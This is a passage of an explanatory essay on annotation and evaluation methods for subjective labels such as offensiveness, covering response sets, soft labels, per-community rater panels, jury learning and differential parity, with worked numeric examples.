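Some of the 12 may have thought either answer was reasonable. Suppose six did, and picked "offensive" only because the form required a single choice. If each rater could instead give a response set, marking every answer they consider reasonable, "not offensive" would get 14 marks and "offensive" would get 12, even though "offensive" won the vote.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of an AI judge, a language model that rates other systems' output in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge by comparing each candidate's ratings with human ratings on a sample of items. If the form allowed raters only one answer per item, the human ratings reflect both what raters believed and how they broke ties.

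An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates the two. For one item, let θ be the share of raters who hold each response set, and let O be the share who choose each answer when they can give only one. Then

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

where E describes slips of attention and F describes how people with a given response set pick one answer from it. In the example, 30% of raters accept only "offensive", 40% accept only "not offensive" and 30% accept both. If nobody slips, and those who accept both pick "offensive" with probability f, the share of votes for "offensive" is 30% + 30% × f. That can be anything from 30% to 60%, and "offensive" wins the vote only if f is above two-thirds. The raters' views are the same throughout.

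Forcing people to choose one label can make the worse judge look better. Suppose the sample has 100 posts, and people consider both "offensive" and "not offensive" reasonable for 30 of them but always choose "offensive" when forced to pick one. Judge A also chooses "offensive" for those 30, but gets 10 of the 70 clear posts wrong. Judge B gets all 70 clear posts right and chooses "not offensive" for the other 30. Judge A agrees with the human labels on 90 posts and judge B on only 70, so a developer would pick A, even though A gave 10 answers that people consider unreasonable and B gave none.

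In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

Changing the form is a cheaper remedy. Guerdan and colleagues call a task underspecified if raters could hold more response sets than the form has options. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible response sets: yes, no, and both. Adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable removes the mismatch. An auditor who already has forced-choice labels could also ask a sample of raters both the original question and the version with "maybe". If half of those who chose "offensive" would also have accepted "not offensive", the auditor can add half of the 12 "offensive" votes to the eight "not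 offensive" votes and recover the 14 raters who accept "not offensive".

Response sets record each person's uncertainty, but they don't help a small group that disagrees with a confident majority. If all 12 outsiders had considered only "offensive" reasonable, the count would have stayed at 12 to 8. The model in the earlier version also assumes that every rater makes mistakes at the same rate and breaks ties in the same way. That assumption is most doubtful in a fairness audit, where outsiders might lean towards "offensive" when unsure about a dialect and the dialect's speakers might lean the other way.

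The method still needs a reasonable number of raters for each post. With 20 raters, an acceptance rate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the difference between 14 marks and 12 marks could easily be due to chance.

### Recording the share of votes

A soft label keeps the share of votes for each label. For the example post, it is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". A system can also predict a distribution, and the auditor then measures how much the two distributions overlap.

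Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, adapted a score for this from satellite imaging, where one patch of an image can be part land and part water. If P is the share of raters who gave item i the label k, and Q is the share the system predicts, then

$$\text{soft F1} = \frac{2\sum_{i,k}\min(P_{ik},Q_{ik})}{\sum_{i,k}(P_{ik}+Q_{ik})}$$

When the shares for each item add up to 100%, soft F1 equals the average overlap between the raters' distribution and the system's. A score of 0.70 means that the system predicted 70% of the raters' judgements correctly. If all the raters agree on every item and the system always gives one label 100%, soft F1 equals ordinary accuracy.

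For the example post, a system that predicts 60% "offensive" scores 1. A system that reproduces only the outsiders' votes, 75% "offensive" (12 of 16), has an overlap with the soft label of 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. A system that reproduces the in-group annotators' unanimous "not offensive" scores 0.40.

The small group is still outvoted, and the reason is general. If in-group annotators supply a share w of the ratings, and the two groups' shares of "offensive" votes differ by Δ, a system that copies the outsiders and ignores the in-group scores

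$$1 - w\Delta$$

Here the value is 1 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.85. Ignoring a group that supplies 5% of the ratings lowers this value by at most 0.05, however strongly its members disagree with everyone else.

Some other scores penalise errors even less. A common one is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The system that copies the outsiders would score about 0.98. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that this score is never lower than the overlap and warn that it can be close to its maximum even when the prediction is poor.

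Collecting the votes is expensive, and label smoothing is a free alternative. It adds the same small amount of doubt to every majority label, so it can't teach a model which items people dispute. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested it on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the real votes were better at recognising which pairs people disputed. Their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.64 with the raters' disagreement, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 for label smoothing.

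Kohli also repeated the training with fewer raters per item. The table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels remained, as a percentage of the improvement with the full set of raters. The safety conversations come from DICES-990, a 2023 collection with at least 58 raters per item.

| Raters per item | Sentence pairs: matching the votes | Sentence pairs: finding disputed items | Safety conversations: matching the votes | Safety conversations: finding disputed items |
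|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About 10 raters were enough to match the votes fairly well, but finding the disputed items took 20 to 50. Kohli calls the safety results exploratory and doesn't expect the exact numbers to carry over to other tasks. These rater counts may also be too low for a real project, because Kohli always used the full set of raters to decide when to stop training.

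These numbers count raters without regard to who they are. If 20% of the pool is in-group and an auditor draws three raters at random for each post, about half the posts (0.8³, or 51%) will have no in-group rater. With 10 raters per post, the figure is still 11%. An auditor who needs the in-group's judgement of every post has to recruit in-group raters deliberately.

### Training on votes and fairness between groups

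Soft labels keep minority votes that a majority label throws away, so training on them might make a model fairer. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two models and two datasets. One dataset contains social media posts, each labelled by three raters, who also marked which minority groups the post targets. The other contains requests for legal help, which lawyers sorted into 33 areas of law, with an average of 5.5 lawyers per request. The paper compares majority-vote training with four methods that use all the votes.

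They defined a fair model as one that performs equally well inside and outside a group. They calculated soft F1 separately for posts that target the group and posts that don't, then divided the lower score by the higher. A result of 1 means equal performance. They then combined these ratios across groups and labels.

Training on all the votes made no significant difference to fairness in seven of eight comparisons for the posts, but significantly improved it in six of eight for the legal requests. The researchers drew thousands of random weightings to check whether the results depended on how they combined the ratios. In most comparisons, majority-vote training was significantly fairer under fewer than 30% of the weightings.

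The benefit disappeared when the weighting put the lowest-scoring groups first. Majority-vote training was then significantly fairer in about half of the weightings for the posts. The researchers call the two approaches comparable here, which may overstate how well soft labels did. This study therefore gives people who care most about the worst-off group no reason to expect soft labels to help.

In the legal data, giving minority votes more weight in training improved fairness up to a point, after which it levelled off. The researchers suspect the votes helped because some came from lawyers with rare specialisms, who recognised problems that particular groups of clients tend to have. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Some comparisons are also very small. In one, 29 requests came from members of a group and eight from everyone else.

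The study has a larger limitation for deciding whose labels to use, because it scores every model against the pooled votes. A model that predicts 60% "offensive" for the example post with the reclaimed word matches the pooled label perfectly. If it also matched the pooled labels on all other posts, it would get a perfect fairness ratio of 1, even though every in-group annotator labelled the example post not offensive.

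### A separate panel for each community

An auditor can avoid pooling the votes by treating each community's votes as a separate reference and publishing the scores side by side, as with verbatim and clean transcripts. The table shows the example post's overlap score against each community's votes.

| System's prediction of "offensive" | All 20 raters | Outsiders | In-group annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
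| 60% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The first system looks perfect against the pooled label, but it predicts only 40% of the in-group's judgements. Publishing the last two columns lets readers see this without accepting the auditor's view of whose judgement should count.

Some datasets already allow this kind of report. *ModelCitizens*, for example, has separate toxicity ratings from in-group annotators and from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about most communities as more toxic than in-group annotators did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic, so an average across all communities could hide both differences.

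Separate panels need more raters than a pooled label because each panel has to be large enough on its own. In the example, none of the four in-group annotators chose "offensive", but the true share in the community could still be as high as 60% (the upper end of an exact 95% interval). With 20 in-group annotators and the same result, the upper end would be 17%. An outsider panel of the same size would bring the total to 40 ratings per post instead of 20.

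Rating more posts doesn't fully make up for a small panel. If the same four people rate 1,000 posts, the auditor learns those four people's views precisely but still knows little about the rest of the community. In-group annotators can also disagree a great deal about reclaimed words, so the auditor needs to keep each panel's distribution of votes, not just its majority label. A majority label alone would hide minority views within the community, just as pooling all annotators can hide the community's views.

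### Choosing the weights openly

Side-by-side scores are useful for an audit, but a moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose making that decision with a simulated jury. The developer decides how many seats go to raters with particular characteristics. The system fills those seats at random with matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the post, and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of the averages as the verdict, so that a few unusual juries don't decide the outcome.

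If the predictions match the votes in the example, 75% of outsiders and no in-group jurors will call the post offensive. When in-group jurors hold a share s of the seats, the expected share of "offensive" votes is 75% × (1 − s).

| In-group seats | Votes for "offensive" | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the original pool | 60% | Offensive |
| One-third | 50% | Tie |
| Half | 37.5% | Not offensive |

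An ordinary majority vote also weights each group, but the weights depend on who happened to sign up as a rater. With a jury, someone has to choose the weights and can be asked to defend them, though the method doesn't determine which weights are right. Giving in-group annotators half the seats would protect the reclaimed word in the example, and would probably lead to more flagged posts among the content about Asian people in *ModelCitizens*.

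The dataset doesn't need every juror's rating of every post, since the system predicts the missing ones. But it does need enough ratings from each kind of juror to learn from, which are hardest to get for small communities. If the system predicts in-group jurors' ratings poorly, the jury may give them half of the seats and still misrepresent their views. So I would be wary of using predicted verdicts as the reference in an audit without first checking them against real people's ratings, separately for each group.

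### Comparing the references before scoring a system

An auditor with two sets of labels can also compare them with each other before running any system. Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, offer a test for this. Let R₀(x) and R₁(x) be two decisions about the same person or post x, and let A(x) be the group it belongs to. The two sets of decisions satisfy differential parity if

$$\left(R_0(x) - R_1(x)\right) \perp A(x)$$

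The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Differential parity allows one set of judgements to be harsher than the other, as long as the difference doesn't depend on the group. Suppose one recruiter rates every woman a point higher than a colleague does, and every man two points lower. The difference depends on gender, so their ratings violate differential parity. The test shows that the first recruiter favours women relative to the second, but not which of them is fair.

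Unlike equalized odds, the result doesn't depend on which set the auditor treats as correct. It resembles convention distance for transcripts but keeps the direction of each difference, so a post that outsiders rate more harshly can cancel out one they rate more leniently.

To apply it to the example, suppose the same 20 people rate eight posts. On four posts with the reclaimed word, the share of outsiders choosing "offensive" exceeds the in-group share by 75, 50, 100 and 75 percentage points, an average of 75. On four posts by other people, the differences are 0, 25, −25 and 0, an average of 0.

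Yu and colleagues report a violation of differential parity when the difference between the averages is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05) and at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the example, the p-value is about 0.002 and the difference is 3.7 standard deviations, so the two panels violate differential parity even with only eight posts.

This can tell an auditor in advance how much the choice of reference will matter. Let h be a system's predicted share of "offensive" votes, and measure its over-flagging of a group by the average of h − R. Switching the reference from R₀ to R₁ changes the gap in over-flagging between groups a and b by

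$$\mathbb{E}[R_0 - R_1 \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[R_0 - R_1 \mid A=b]$$

The system's prediction h cancels out, so in the example, switching from the outsiders' labels to the in-group's increases the gap by 75 points for every system. h doesn't cancel out for false positive rates or word error rates, which also depend on which items a system gets wrong, but a large difference between the references is still a good warning.

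The definition requires the differences to have the same distribution in both groups, but the test compares only their averages. If outsiders were 50 points harsher than the in-group on half of the group's posts and 50 points more lenient on the other half, the average difference would be zero, and the panels would pass the test despite disagreeing about every post.

It also requires both sets of decisions to cover the same people or posts. Otherwise an apparent difference between raters could come from differences in what they rated. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of a 2010 study of basketball referees, which concluded that white referees called more extra fouls on Black players than Black referees did. The referees worked different games, so Black players might have committed more fouls in the games with white referees.

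Many datasets don't have two panels' ratings of the same items, so Yu and colleagues suggest comparing the panels through a model. The auditor trains the model on the first panel's labels, then measures its average error against each panel on the posts that panel rated. If, on posts with the reclaimed word, the model's predictions average 5 points below the outsiders' labels and 70 points above the in-group's, the estimated difference between the panels is 75 points. The auditor repeats the calculation for the other posts and compares the two estimates.

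The researchers tested the bridge on 5,500 photographs of faces that the same 60 people had rated for beauty. They pretended that each rater in a pair had seen only half the photographs, then checked the estimates against the full data. The bridge missed 7.5% of the real violations by sex or race and reported violations in 9.5% of the cases that had none. A simpler method that compared the raters' average scores without a bridge gave no false alarms but missed 64% of the real violations. This test was favourable because the two halves were random samples of the same photographs. If in-group annotators had rated posts from a different website, the model's errors could differ for reasons unrelated to the panels.

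Differential parity depends more on the number of items than on the number of raters, and it can work with one decision per panel for each item. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 400 items in each group. Smaller samples can easily miss such a difference. Yu and colleagues compared members of a PhD admissions committee on 148 applicants, and several differences of about 0.26 standard deviations between applicants with and without a US degree were not significant.

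One committee member rated applicants with US degrees significantly lower, relative to the committee's final consensus, in both 2022 and 2023. Yu and colleagues treat the consensus as the ground truth and suggest warning that member about the bias. They consider the consensus reliable because it showed no relative bias from one year to the next. But a committee that favoured US degrees equally in both years would also have passed that check. In that case, the warning would have gone to the member who was correcting for the committee's bias.
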